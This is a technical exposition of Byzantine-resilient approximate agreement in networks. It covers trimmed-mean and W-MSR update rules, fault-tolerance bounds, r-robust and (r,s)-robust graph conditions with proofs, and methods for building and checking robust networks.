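The false report x can move the trimmed mean only between 11 and 13, while the honest average is 12. Raising x from 14 to 1,000 has no further effect. For values between 10 and 14, however, x affects the trimmed mean more than the plain mean, because the trimmed mean averages two numbers instead of four.

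The limits of 11 and 13 follow a general pattern. With f false reports, the trimmed mean is at least the average of the d − 2f smallest honest values and at most the average of the d − 2f largest. It reaches one of these limits when all the faulty nodes report values beyond the same end of the honest range. The limits are closer together if the honest values are close together or if d is large compared with f.

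### Staying in range and keeping an honest report

With d ≥ 2f + 1, the output stays within the range of the honest values, but the values that survive trimming may all come from faulty nodes. Suppose two honest in-neighbours report 0 and 10, a faulty one reports 5, and f = 1. The node discards 0 and 10 and adopts 5, so the faulty node alone determines the output. The output is still valid, because the faulty node could only choose a value between 0 and 10.

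At least one honest report survives if d ≥ 3f + 1, because trimming leaves d − 2f ≥ f + 1 reports and at most f of those are false.

Neither bound can be lowered. If d = 2f, trimming removes every report. No other way of combining the reports would do better, because a node that receives f reports of 0 and f of 1 cannot determine which half is honest. If d = 3f, suppose f honest nodes report 0, f honest nodes report 10 and f faulty nodes report 5. Trimming then leaves only the f false reports.

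The condition d ≥ 3f + 1 counts a node's in-neighbours, while n ≥ 3f + 1 counts all the nodes in the network. In a fully connected network of 3f + 1 nodes, each node has only 3f in-neighbours. The list in the 1985 algorithm has 3f + 1 entries because it includes the node's own value. After trimming, f + 1 entries remain, at least one of which comes from an honest node. Any two honest nodes' trimmed lists also share at least one entry, which allows the nodes to converge.

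A node can also leave its own value out of the trimming. Vaidya and colleagues have each node trim the d reports from its in-neighbours and average the remaining d − 2f with its current value. An honest node's average therefore always includes at least one honest value, its own, even if d is only 2f + 1.

### The MSR family, the midpoint and the median

In *Reaching approximate agreement with mixed-mode faults*, Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh (1994) studied a family of such rules, which became known as Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR) algorithms. Each rule reduces the list by discarding extreme values, selects some or all of the remaining values, and takes their mean. The rules differ mainly in which values they select. The plain trimmed mean selects all the remaining values, while the 1985 rule selects every f-th one.

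Their analysis also separates faults by how much damage they can do. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) restates the result that MSR algorithms need n > 3a + 2s + e nodes. Here a is the number of faulty nodes that send different values to different recipients, s is the number that send the same false value to everyone, and e is the number whose fault is obvious to all, such as a crashed machine. Ten nodes can tolerate one fault of the first kind and two of each of the others, since 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. If all five faulty nodes could send conflicting values, sixteen nodes would be needed.

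Obvious faults do less harm because the node can stop guarding against them. If one report fails to arrive in a synchronous round, at most f − 1 of the others are false. *Exploiting omissive faults in synchronous approximate agreement* (Azadmanesh and Kieckhafer, 2000) presents a variant that uses missing messages and keeps full protection against Byzantine nodes.

To compare the rules, suppose f = 2 and a node whose own value is 9 receives the reports 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 20, 95 and 95. Only the two 95s are false.

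| Rule | Values it averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 | 13.2 |
| Every f-th survivor | 10, 12, 20 | 14 |
| Midpoint of the survivors | 10, 20 | 15 |
| Median | 12 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean with own value added | 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 | 12.5 |
| W-MSR | 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 | 12 |

The midpoint is the average of the smallest and largest survivors, so the single high reading of 20 pulls it up the most. With exactly 3f + 1 values, it coincides with the 1985 rule, which then selects only those two survivors. In a fully connected network, the midpoint halves the honest range in every round, but this guarantee does not improve with many more honest nodes, whereas the factor c grows with n.

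The median amounts to trimming as much as possible. It stays within the honest range whenever fewer than half of the reports are false, and it needs no fault budget. But repeating it does not reliably produce agreement. Suppose seven fully connected nodes include two Byzantine nodes, two honest nodes that hold 0, and three honest nodes that hold 1. The Byzantine nodes send 0 to the nodes that hold 0, which see four zeros and three ones and stay at 0. They send 1 to the nodes that hold 1, which stay at 1. This can continue forever, even though n > 3f. With f = 2, the 1985 rule would give the nodes at 0 a new value of 0.5, because their trimmed list is 0, 0, 1.

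### Why W-MSR keeps the node's own value

A node that follows the protocol knows that its own value is honest, yet an MSR rule may discard that value as one of the f extremes. Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR), the rule that LeBlanc and colleagues introduced for networks with missing links, avoids this by comparing every report with the node's own value:

1. If fewer than f reports are larger than its own value, the node discards all of those. Otherwise it discards the f largest reports.
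2. It treats smaller reports in the same way.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and everything that remains. The weights sum to 1, and each is at least some fixed α > 0.

In the table, only the report of 8 is smaller than the node's own value of 9, so W-MSR discards one low report where ordinary trimming discards two. W-MSR also allows unequal weights and uses every remaining value, whereas an MSR rule may use only some of them.

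Keeping its own value also makes the node safe whatever its in-degree. If a report larger than its own value survives, the node must have discarded f reports at least as large. At least one of these f + 1 reports, counting the survivor, is honest, so the survivor does not exceed the largest honest value. A survivor no larger than the node's own value cannot exceed the largest honest value either, because the node is itself honest. The same argument applies at the lower end. If a node has so few in-neighbours that it discards every report, it keeps its current value.

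LeBlanc and colleagues call this proof straightforward and only outline it. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) gives the full proof, checked with the proof assistant Coq, for at most f malicious nodes in the whole network. The check also revealed an imprecision in the original paper's statement of its main convergence theorem.

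Trimming can keep a node's value in the valid range without moving it toward agreement. If a node has 2f in-neighbours, f reporting values higher than its own and f reporting lower ones, it discards every report and never changes its value. It cannot safely do otherwise, because either group's reports could be false and only its own value is certain to be valid. This is why Vaidya and colleagues require d ≥ 2f + 1 for agreement even though their nodes use their own values.

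The names have since changed meaning. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) uses "MSR" for a rule that removes values by their position relative to a reference point, which is the distinctive feature of W-MSR.

### When the fault budget is wrong

The pairing argument fails when the actual number of false reports, b, exceeds f. Suppose f is still 1, the honest in-neighbours report 10, 12 and 14, and two faulty ones each report 1,000. The node discards 10 and one of the false reports, then averages 12, 14 and 1,000 to get 342. The faulty nodes can raise this average without limit by reporting larger values.

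Even with more than f false reports in total, the output stays valid as long as no more than f of them lie above the honest range and no more than f lie below it. If the two false reports are −1,000 and 1,000, for example, the node discards both and obtains 12. Random sensor faults may fall on both sides and go unnoticed for a long time, whereas colluding nodes would all choose the same side. If both false reports are 1,000, the median is 14, which is still valid because three of the five reports are honest.

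Setting f higher than the number of Byzantine nodes keeps the output within the range of the honest values but discards more honest reports. With ten reports, f = 1 leaves eight to average and f = 4 leaves two. The loss matters most when the unusual reports are the important ones. If nine rain gauges read 0 and one under a cloudburst reads 10, the average rainfall is 1, but the trimmed mean for f = 1 is 0.

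Overestimating f can also prevent agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe two groups of four honest nodes in which each node receives reports from the three others in its group and from two in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 0 and the other at 1. With f = 2, every W-MSR node discards both reports from the other group and keeps its starting value. With f = 1 and equal weights, each node discards only one of those two reports, so the groups move to 0.2 and 0.8 after one round and continue towards 0.5.

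The right budget can be hard to determine if faults move around. The 1985 algorithm tolerates a changing set of faulty nodes as long as no more than f are faulty at once. However, a node that has just recovered may still hold a value that an attacker planted. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues count such nodes with their formula for mixed faults. If up to f nodes are under attack in a round and f more have just recovered, the requirement depends on what the recovering nodes do:

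- If they know they were compromised and stay silent for a round, n must exceed 4f.
- If they unknowingly send the same corrupted value to everyone, n must exceed 5f.
- If they send out messages that the attacker had already prepared, n must exceed 6f.

### Trimming without synchronous rounds

In an asynchronous network, messages can take arbitrarily long, so a node cannot tell a faulty in-neighbour that sends nothing from an honest one whose message is late. It can safely wait for only d − f reports, because the other f may never come. But the missing reports may all be honest, and f of those that arrived may be false. To trim f reports from each end and keep at least one, the node needs d − f ≥ 2f + 1, or d ≥ 3f + 1. The pairing argument then applies to the reports that arrived, so the output is valid. Vaidya and colleagues prove that d ≥ 3f + 1 is necessary for rules in which a node waits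 for d − f reports and combines them with its current value.

Such rules also need n > 5f to reach agreement, even in a fully connected network. Two honest nodes that each wait for n − f values, their own included, may share as few as n − 3f honest senders. Trimming f values from each end can remove another 2f shared entries, which leaves n − 5f. The asynchronous version of the algorithm by Dolev and colleagues therefore assumes n ≥ 5f + 1. It selects every 2f-th remaining value because two honest nodes' lists can now differ in 2f entries.

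With n = 5f the nodes can stall. Suppose 2f honest nodes hold 0, another 2f hold 1, and the f Byzantine nodes send −1 to the first group and 2 to the second. Each node in the first group waits for 4f values. If f of the ones arrive late, it receives f reports of −1, 2f zeros and f ones. If the ones are false, a valid output cannot be above 0, and if the reports of −1 are false, it cannot be below 0. The node therefore has to stay at 0, and by the same reasoning the nodes in the second group stay at 1.

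Attiya, Flam and Welch (2025) show in *Why Canonical Rounds Fail for Optimal Byzantine Resilience* that the obstacle is the waiting rule, not trimming itself. In their model, a node moves to the next round once it has any n − f messages from the current one, whatever they contain. If n ≤ 5f, no such algorithm can guarantee approximate agreement within a bounded number of rounds, even if nodes remember and send their entire history and use random numbers. If nodes also ignore messages that arrive after their round has ended, an adversary can prevent a decision.

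Later algorithms need only n > 3f because they make nodes wait for particular messages. *Asynchronous Approximate Agreement with Quadratic Communication* (Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer, 2024) credits Abraham, Amit and Dolev with the first such algorithm, in 2004. Its nodes send values by reliable broadcast, which Bracha developed in the 1980s to stop a faulty sender from convincing different honest nodes of different values.

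Reliable broadcast consists of threshold votes. Nodes first echo the value they received from the sender. A node declares itself ready for a value after receiving more than (n + f)/2 matching echoes, or f + 1 matching declarations from other nodes, at least one of which must be honest. It accepts the value after receiving 2f + 1 matching declarations. At least f + 1 of those came from honest nodes and will eventually reach everyone, so the other honest nodes also declare themselves ready and accept the value.

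In the 2004 algorithm, nodes also report whose values they have accepted, and they wait until any two honest nodes are certain to share values from at least n − f senders. Trimming f values from each end can remove at most 2f of these shared values, leaving at least n − 3f. When n > 3f, the trimmed lists therefore have at least one entry in common, as in the synchronous algorithm.

Each reliable broadcast takes on the order of n² messages, and every node broadcasts in every iteration, so each iteration takes on the order of n³ messages. Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer reduce this to the order of n² per round by using neither reliable broadcast nor trimming. Their nodes narrow down an interval by repeatedly voting on which half to search, with extra steps for when they don't quite agree. If M is the largest magnitude among the honest inputs, this takes about 6 log₂(M/ε + 1) rounds plus a smaller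 term. For inputs up to 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.01, the main term is about 100 rounds.

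## Network conditions under which trimming leads to agreement

Trimming keeps every honest node within the honest range on any network, but it does not by itself make the nodes agree. In the earlier example with two groups of four honest nodes and f = 2, no value changed. Agreement requires a node inside a group to keep some reports from outside it after trimming. This depends on which nodes receive reports from which others. Two teams independently worked out the exact network condition around 2012.

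### The partition condition

Vaidya and colleagues consider rules in which a node computes its new value from its current value and the latest reports, with no memory of earlier rounds. Up to f nodes are Byzantine. The condition concerns every way of dividing the nodes into four groups F, L, C and R, where F has at most f nodes, L and R each have at least one, and C may be empty. In every such division, at least one of these statements must be true:

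- some node in L has at least f + 1 in-neighbours in C and R combined;
- some node in R has at least f + 1 in-neighbours in L and C combined.

F stands for the nodes that might be faulty, L and R for two groups that disagree, and C for everyone else.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some division violates both statements. Let the nodes in F be faulty, and let L start at 0, R at 1 and C anywhere in between. In each round the faulty nodes send −1 to L, 2 to R and some value between 0 and 1 to C. A node in L then holds 0 and receives 0 from the rest of L, −1 from F, and at most f reports from C and R, some of which may be above 0.

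A node in L cannot tell whether the faulty nodes are those in F or its own in-neighbours in C and R, which number at most f. If F is faulty, the lowest honest value is 0, so a valid new value cannot be below 0. If the in-neighbours in C and R are faulty, the highest honest value is 0, so a valid new value cannot be above 0. The node has to satisfy both cases, so it stays at 0. By the same reasoning, every node in R stays at 1. The nodes in C receive only values between 0 and 1 and must remain in that interval. The next round therefore starts from the same situation, and L and R never agree.

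Since this argument does not depend on trimming, no other rule without memory can do better on such a network.

The condition implies two limits from earlier sections. The first is that n must be at least 3f + 1. If n ≤ 3f, we can divide the nodes into F, L and R with at most f nodes in each, so neither L nor R has enough nodes to supply f + 1 in-neighbours to a node in the other. The second is that, when f ≥ 1, every node needs an in-degree of at least 2f + 1. Suppose some node has only 2f in-neighbours. Let L contain only that node, and put f of its in-neighbours in F and all the other nodes in R. The node then has only f in-neighbours in R, and L's single node cannot supply f + 1 in-neighbours to any node in R.

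Meeting both limits does not guarantee agreement. For f = 2, the two groups of four meet both, with n = 8 and an in-degree of 5, but they still stall without agreeing.

For asynchronous networks, Vaidya and colleagues replace f + 1 with 2f + 1 in both statements, which gives the limits n > 5f and d ≥ 3f + 1 from the previous section.

### How agreement spreads

Vaidya and colleagues also prove that the condition is sufficient for their trimming rule, which gives equal weight to a node's own value and each surviving report. They do this by tracking how one group of honest nodes pulls the others' values toward its own.

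The honest nodes are divided into two non-empty groups, A and B. In each step, every node in B with at least f + 1 in-neighbours in A moves to A. If this eventually empties B, then A propagates to B. The process resembles the Certified Propagation Algorithm, except that either group may spread.

The partition condition guarantees that at least one of the groups A and B propagates to the other. Suppose A grows to A′ and then stalls, leaving B′ behind. Suppose B′ then grows and also stalls, leaving A″ behind. Let L = A″, let R = B′, and let C be the nodes that B′ gained before it stalled. No node in L has f + 1 in-neighbours in C and R combined, because B′ could not grow any further. No node in R has f + 1 in-neighbours in L and C combined, because L and C make up A′, which had also stalled. This division violates the condition, so B′ cannot stall. B contains B′, so B propagates to A.

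The convergence proof splits the honest nodes at the midpoint of their range of values at the start of a phase and applies this result to the two halves. Let μ and U be the smallest and largest honest values at that point. One half propagates to the other in some number of steps l. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values in the half that propagates, so M − m is at most (U − μ)/2. Let α be the smallest weight that any node gives to a value it uses. With equal weights, α is 1/(d + 1 − 2f), where d is the largest in-degree.

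Every value that remains after trimming is at least μ, so if a node gives some value w a weight of at least α, its new value is at least μ + α(w − μ). A node in the spreading group uses its own value, which is at least m, so after one round its value is at least μ + α(m − μ).

A node that joins the group has at least f + 1 in-neighbours in it. If the node keeps one of their reports, the same bound applies. If it discards them all, some must have come from the top and some from the bottom, since it removes only f from each end. The remaining reports then lie between reports from the group, so they are at least as large as the smallest of those, and the bound applies again.

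Each step costs at most another factor of α. After l rounds, every honest value is at least μ + α^l(m − μ) and, by the mirror-image argument, at most U − α^l(U − M). Subtracting the first from the second gives

new range ≤ (1 − α^l)(U − μ) + α^l(M − m) ≤ (1 − α^l/2)(U − μ).

The ½ in the final factor comes from splitting the honest nodes at the midpoint. Because l is at most n − f − 1, the factor stays below 1 by a fixed margin, and repeating the argument shows that the range converges to 0.

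Vaidya and colleagues give the example of a ring of five nodes with f = 1, in which each node receives from the three nodes before it. Suppose node 5 is Byzantine, nodes 1 and 3 start at 0, and nodes 2 and 4 start at 1. Nodes 2 and 4 cannot spread, because nodes 1 and 3 each have only one in-neighbour among them. Nodes 1 and 3 can spread, first to node 4, which receives from both of them, and then to node 2, which receives from nodes 1 and 4. This takes two steps, so l = 2. Each node keeps one report and averages it with its own value, so α = ½ and, by the bound, the range shrinks by at least an eighth in two rounds.

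Suppose node 5 tries to keep the others apart by sending 0 to nodes 1 and 3 and 1 to node 2.

| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Honest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Node 5 can keep node 2's value at 1 for one round, but node 5 has no link to node 4, whose value starts changing immediately and then pulls node 2's value down. The range of values falls to 0.31 in four rounds, although the bound guarantees only a fall to 0.77.

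The bound can be much further from actual behaviour in larger networks. With f = 1, a largest in-degree of 10 and l = 3, α is 1/9 and the factor is 1 − 1/1,458, which guarantees only that the range halves within about 3,000 rounds. The bound proves that the values converge, but it is too loose to predict how fast.

### Robust networks

LeBlanc and colleagues express the requirement as r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more in-neighbours outside that group. The two groups need not cover the whole network.

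This definition is the partition condition in another form. Once we remove F, L and R are two disjoint groups of the remaining nodes, and C and R together are all the remaining nodes outside L. The condition therefore requires the honest subnetwork (the honest nodes and the links among them) to be (f+1)-robust whichever nodes are faulty.

A few properties help to give a sense of the scale:

- A network is 1-robust exactly when at least one node can reach all the others along the arrows. This is the requirement for plain averaging to converge without faults.
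- No network of n nodes is more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust, and a fully connected network reaches that maximum.
- Adding links never lowers robustness, and removing up to k incoming links from every node lowers r by at most k.

The last property gives a test that can be applied without knowing which nodes are faulty. If the whole network is (2f+1)-robust and each honest node has at most f faulty in-neighbours, the honest subnetwork is at least (f+1)-robust.

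If faulty nodes send the same value to everyone, r-robustness is not quite the right measure, because it guarantees only one node with enough in-neighbours outside its group, and that node may be faulty. LeBlanc and colleagues give a 3-robust example with two groups, each with only one node that has three in-neighbours outside the group. With f = 2, both of these nodes can be malicious, and if they keep their starting values, the two groups never agree.

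They therefore count how many such nodes there are. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups, at least one of these statements is true:

1. every node in the first group has at least r in-neighbours outside that group;
2. every node in the second group has at least r in-neighbours outside that group;
3. at least s nodes in the two groups together have at least r in-neighbours outside their own group.

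The definition needs the first two statements to handle small groups. If one group is a single node and the other is the rest of the network, only that node can have two or more in-neighbours outside its group, however dense the network is. With s = 1, the definition is the same as r-robustness.

### The conditions for W-MSR

LeBlanc and colleagues use these definitions to determine when W-MSR, which discards only values more extreme than the node's own, brings all honest nodes to a common value within the honest range.

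| Faulty nodes | Necessary condition | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to f malicious nodes in the whole network | (f+1, f+1)-robust network | the same |
| Up to f malicious nodes among each honest node's in-neighbours | (f+1)-robust network | (2f+1)-robust network |
| Up to f Byzantine nodes, in the whole network or among each honest node's in-neighbours | (f+1)-robust honest subnetwork | the same |

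The conditions in the first and last rows are both necessary and sufficient for those fault models. The middle row leaves a gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions because a local budget does not limit the total number of malicious nodes, so all of the s well-informed nodes might be malicious, however large s is. The sufficient condition instead ensures that some honest node has 2f + 1 in-neighbours outside its group, at least f + 1 of them honest. LeBlanc and colleagues show that 2f-robustness does not always suffice.

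The limit on malicious nodes can also be set as a fraction φ of each node's in-neighbours. Trimming then guarantees agreement if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with a fraction greater than 2φ of its in-neighbours outside that group.

In a fully connected network, the conditions reduce to counts of nodes. The network is (f+1, f+1)-robust if n ≥ 2f + 1, so W-MSR tolerates malicious nodes as long as they are a minority. With f Byzantine nodes, the honest subnetwork has n − f nodes and is ⌈(n − f)/2⌉-robust. Its robustness is at least f + 1 only if n ≥ 3f + 1, the bound that Pease, Shostak and Lamport found for exact agreement.

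Byzantine and malicious nodes affect trimming differently, as in a fully connected network of three nodes where one is faulty and the honest nodes hold 0 and 1. A Byzantine node can send 0 to the first honest node and 1 to the second. Each honest node then discards the other's value and keeps its own. A malicious node must send the same value x to both. If x is 0.5, both honest nodes keep it and move towards each other. If x is 0, the node at 1 moves down. If x is 5, the node at 0 discards it and moves up towards 1.

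Even when every node is honest, trimming with parameter f guarantees agreement if and only if the network is (f+1)-robust, as Zhang, Fata and Sundaram note in *A Notion of Robustness in Complex Networks*. Plain averaging needs only 1-robustness, but a designer who sets f = 3 as a precaution needs a 4-robust network even if no fault ever occurs.

In LeBlanc and colleagues' 14-node simulation, the honest nodes agree under W-MSR because the network is (2,2)-robust and so tolerates one malicious node (first row of the table). The researchers then delete each link with probability one half in nine of every ten rounds, so only every tenth round is certain to have a (2,2)-robust network. The honest nodes still agree, but more slowly.

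A corollary for changing networks requires the network to be (f+1, f+1)-robust only from time to time, with a fixed upper limit on the gaps. Between those times, honest nodes that have left an extreme group drift back only gradually, because each keeps giving weight to its own value. Designers may still prefer a stricter requirement. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025), on robots whose communication network can change, relies on (f+1, f+1)-robustness at all times.

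### The proof for malicious nodes

To prove that (f+1, f+1)-robustness is necessary, suppose it fails for two groups. Then at most f nodes across both groups have f + 1 or more in-neighbours outside their own group, and each group has at least one node with fewer. Let the first group start at 0, the second at 1 and all other nodes at values in between. Suppose the nodes with f + 1 or more outside in-neighbours are malicious and never change their values. Each honest node in the two groups then receives at most f values from outside its group, all on the same side of its own value, and discards them, so the groups stay at 0 and 1.

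The proof of sufficiency is by contradiction. Under W-MSR the largest honest value never rises and the smallest never falls, so each approaches a limit. Call these limits A and a, and suppose that A > a. Choose ε₀ > 0 small enough that A − ε₀ > a + ε₀. The high group contains every node, honest or malicious, with a value above A − ε₀, and the low group contains every such node with a value below a + ε₀. The groups are disjoint, and both contain honest nodes.

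Robustness now guarantees an honest node with at least f + 1 in-neighbours outside its own group. Suppose it is in the high group. All of those in-neighbours have values of at most A − ε₀. The node discards at most f values below its own, so it keeps at least one of them and gives it a weight of at least α. If we wait until the largest honest value is below A + ε for some tiny ε, the node's new value is at most

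(1 − α)(A + ε) + α(A − ε₀) = A − [αε₀ − (1 − α)ε].

The node's new value is therefore at most A − ε₁, where ε₁ = αε₀ − (1 − α)ε. The same bound applies to honest nodes that were already outside the high group, because they give their own values a weight of at least α. If we redraw both groups with the smaller margin ε₁, no honest node has entered either group and at least one has left.

After N rounds of this step, where N is the number of honest nodes, one of the groups has no honest nodes left. If it is the high group, the largest honest value is below A, which is impossible because this value falls towards A and never passes it. The low group leads to the same contradiction. The only remaining requirement is that the margin stays positive throughout, which holds if ε is small enough compared with α^N·ε₀.

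The proof assumes that each malicious node sends the same value to all its neighbours. The groups in the proof include faulty nodes as well as honest ones, and a faulty node needs a single value to determine whether it belongs to a group. A Byzantine node can send a high value to one neighbour and a low value to another, so the condition for Byzantine nodes refers only to the honest subnetwork.

### What the machine check found

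Tekriwal and colleagues verified this theorem in Coq for fixed networks, but had to fill in several steps that the published proof omits.

One gap in the original argument is in the claim that some honest node has f + 1 in-neighbours outside its group. The argument covers only the third statement in the definition of (r, s)-robustness, where f + 1 nodes have this many outside in-neighbours and cannot all be malicious. Under the first or second statement, every node in a group has enough outside in-neighbours, but the proof must still show that the group contains an honest node. Tekriwal and colleagues prove that it does. The honest node with the largest value is always in the high group, because the largest honest value never falls below its limit.

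The original necessity argument had no fully specified counterexample, so Tekriwal and colleagues constructed one, including the weights. They also found a problem in the definitions. A malicious node is one that at some point departs from the normal update, but the original paper defines the weights in that update only for honest nodes, so there is no normal value to compare a faulty node's value with. Tekriwal and colleagues define weights for all nodes and leave faulty nodes free to ignore them.

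The theorem's statement was imprecise. The correct reading is that the honest nodes agree under every choice of faulty nodes, faulty behaviour and starting values if and only if the network is (f+1, f+1)-robust. The equivalence does not hold for each choice separately, because a network without this robustness can still reach agreement when nobody attacks it or when every node starts at the same value.

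These corrections do not change the condition. The check does not cover Byzantine nodes, local budgets or changing networks, whose proofs exist only on paper.

### Building robust networks

LeBlanc and colleagues show how to extend a robust network one node at a time. If a network is (r, s)-robust and a new node receives from at least r + s − 1 existing nodes, no matter which, the enlarged network is also (r, s)-robust.

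The proof considers where the new node v can be. If v is in neither of the two groups, the old network already provides what the definition requires. If v forms a group on its own, all its in-neighbours are outside, and there are at least r of them. If v shares a group with older nodes, the old network satisfies one of the three statements for the two groups without v. If that is the third statement, or the one about the other group, it still holds after v is added. Otherwise, every older node in v's group has at least r in-neighbours outside the group, and there are fewer than s such nodes. At most s − 1 of v's in-neighbours can then be inside the group, so v also has at least r outside.

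For f malicious nodes in total, r and s are both f + 1, so each new node needs 2f + 1 incoming links. For (2f+1)-robustness, which covers local budgets and Byzantine nodes, r is 2f + 1 and s is 1, so each new node again needs 2f + 1 links. Only the starting network differs. With f = 2, the first case can start from five fully connected nodes, while the second needs nine. Growing the nine-node network to 100 nodes takes 36 + 91 × 5 = 491 two-way links out of a possible 4,950. Five links per new node is also the minimum for two Byzantine nodes, because the partition condition requires an in-degree of 2f + 1.

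The growth rule also covers preferential attachment, a standard model of how real networks form, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Networks that grow this way are robust if the starting network is robust and each new node adds enough links.

Ring layouts are another option. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) shows that if each node in a ring receives from the k nodes before it, the network is at least ⌈k/2⌉-robust, whatever its size. This guarantees (2f + 1)-robustness when each node has 4f + 1 incoming links, nearly twice as many as the growth rule requires. But the layout is uniform, so no small core of nodes has most of the links.

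A network needs far more links to have the highest possible robustness for its number of nodes. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) derives the minimum number of two-way links. When the number of nodes n is odd and γ = ⌈n/2⌉, a γ-robust network must contain a group of γ + 1 nodes that are all linked to one another. Only γ − 2 nodes lie outside this group, so no node in the group can have γ neighbours outside it. Some outside node must therefore have at least γ links to the group. Moving that node into the group and repeating the argument until no nodes remain outside gives at least γ(γ + 1)/2 + γ(γ − 2) = 3γ(γ − 1)/2 links.

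Their construction meets the bound exactly by linking each of the γ − 2 remaining nodes to any γ nodes of the fully connected core. Nine nodes need 30 of the 36 possible links to be 5-robust. For ten nodes, a similar construction needs 33 of 45. As n grows, the minimum share of links approaches three quarters. Tolerating the largest possible number of malicious nodes can require even more links. LeBlanc and colleagues show that for odd n, only the fully connected network is (⌈n/2⌉, ⌈n/2⌉)-robust.

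Large random networks tend to be robust without being designed for it. Zhang and colleagues study networks in which each pair of nodes has a link with probability p. For a fixed r, as p rises past a threshold of (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n, almost all large networks go from having some node with fewer than r neighbours to being r-robust. For 1,000 nodes and r = 3, the threshold is p ≈ 0.011, or about 11 neighbours per node on average. In general, r-robustness is a much stronger property than every node having r neighbours, but in these random networks the two appear together. This does not guarantee that any particular random network is robust.

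### Checking a given network

Checking whether a particular network meets the definition is hard because the definition covers every pair of disjoint groups of nodes. LeBlanc and colleagues' 14-node network has about 2.4 million such pairs, and a network of 30 nodes has about 100 trillion.

Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for every r ≥ 2, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on all networks unless P = NP. One pair of groups that violates the condition is enough to show that a network is not r-robust, and such a pair is quick to check. No comparably short proof is known for networks that are r-robust.

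The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about networks. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula, whose clauses have three terms each, can be assigned true or false so that every clause has at least one true and one false term. Zhang and colleagues build a network with two large fully connected blocks, one for true and one for false, and attach small sets of nodes for the variables and clauses. The blocks are too dense to split, so any bad pair of groups must have one block in each group. Each variable node then falls on the true or the false side. If all three terms of a clause fell on the same side, some node would have r neighbours outside its group, and the pair would not be bad. A bad pair therefore exists exactly when such an assignment exists.

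Exact answers may still be possible for moderate networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) turns the search for a bad pair into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, which commercial solvers can handle. An exhaustive search that stops early gives only an upper bound on robustness. A solver of this kind can also give a lower bound, which a designer needs for a guarantee, because it can rule out bad pairs without listing them.

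Quick tests also settle some cases. Lee and Panagou's link count gives an upper bound on robustness, since no network with fewer than 3r(r − 1)/2 two-way links is r-robust. For a lower bound, *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (2015) uses the isoperimetric constant, which is the smallest ratio of links leaving a group to nodes in the group, among all groups with at most half the network's nodes. If this constant exceeds r − 1, the nodes in any such group have more than r − 1 outside neighbours on average, so at least one of them has at least r. Of any two disjoint groups, at least one has no more than half the nodes, so the network is r-robust.

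The isoperimetric constant is hard to compute, but half the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix is a lower bound on it and is quick to calculate. For fully connected networks, this test gives the exact answer, ⌈n/2⌉. For other networks, it can give a value far below the true one, and Lee and Panagou describe such bounds as too loose for many networks. They also note that the faster heuristic and machine-learning methods either lack guarantees or assume a particular kind of network.

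Robustness is easy to check if some nodes are leaders whose value the others should follow. A network is strongly r-robust with respect to its leaders if every non-empty group of followers contains a node with at least r in-neighbours outside the group. This condition involves single groups instead of pairs, so it can be checked with a growth process like the earlier test for broadcast. The process starts with the leaders and repeatedly adds any follower that has at least r in-neighbours already included. The network passes if every follower is eventually added, because the first member of any group to be added must have had r in-neighbours outside that group. If the process stalls, the remaining followers form a group that violates the condition.

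In *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025), the agents run such a process themselves, with r = 2f + 1, while their network changes. Each follower marks itself as included once at least 2f + 1 of its in-neighbours are marked. A faulty agent can falsely mark itself, but it then only acts as an extra leader. If at most f of a follower's in-neighbours are faulty, at least f + 1 of the marked agents it counted are honest. The agents can find out which of them belong to a sufficiently robust part of the network, even when the network as a whole is not robust.

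## Networks in which trimming stalls, and the repairs

A trimming node cannot distinguish a false extreme value from an honest report by a group with different values. If a network's layout keeps two such groups apart, each can discard everything it receives from the other, and the honest nodes never agree. LeBlanc et al. and Vaidya et al. give five examples, and in two of them trimming stalls even if every node is honest.

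### Stalls without any faulty node

The two groups of four from earlier sections are one such case. With f = 2, the network is not 3-robust because no node in either group has three in-neighbours outside its own group.

Connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split a network, is the standard measure of how well connected it is, but a poor guide to whether trimming will work. This network has connectivity 5, or 2f + 1, which is enough to withstand two malicious nodes if the honest nodes know the layout and can use separate paths through it. LeBlanc and colleagues show that for any n and any f up to n/2, W-MSR can stall on some network with connectivity ⌊n/2⌋ + f − 1. For 100 nodes and f = 2, that is a connectivity of 51. W-MSR can also fail when every node sends to all but one of the others, for instance if nearly all of them leave out the same node.

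Adding one one-way link between the groups ends the stall. Suppose the groups start at 0 and 1, and a node at 0 gains a third in-neighbour at 1. The node discards two of the 1s, keeps the third and moves to 0.2. In the next round, the other nodes in its group discard the 1s but keep the 0.2, and move to 0.05. The network is now 3-robust, so the eight nodes eventually agree if all are honest.

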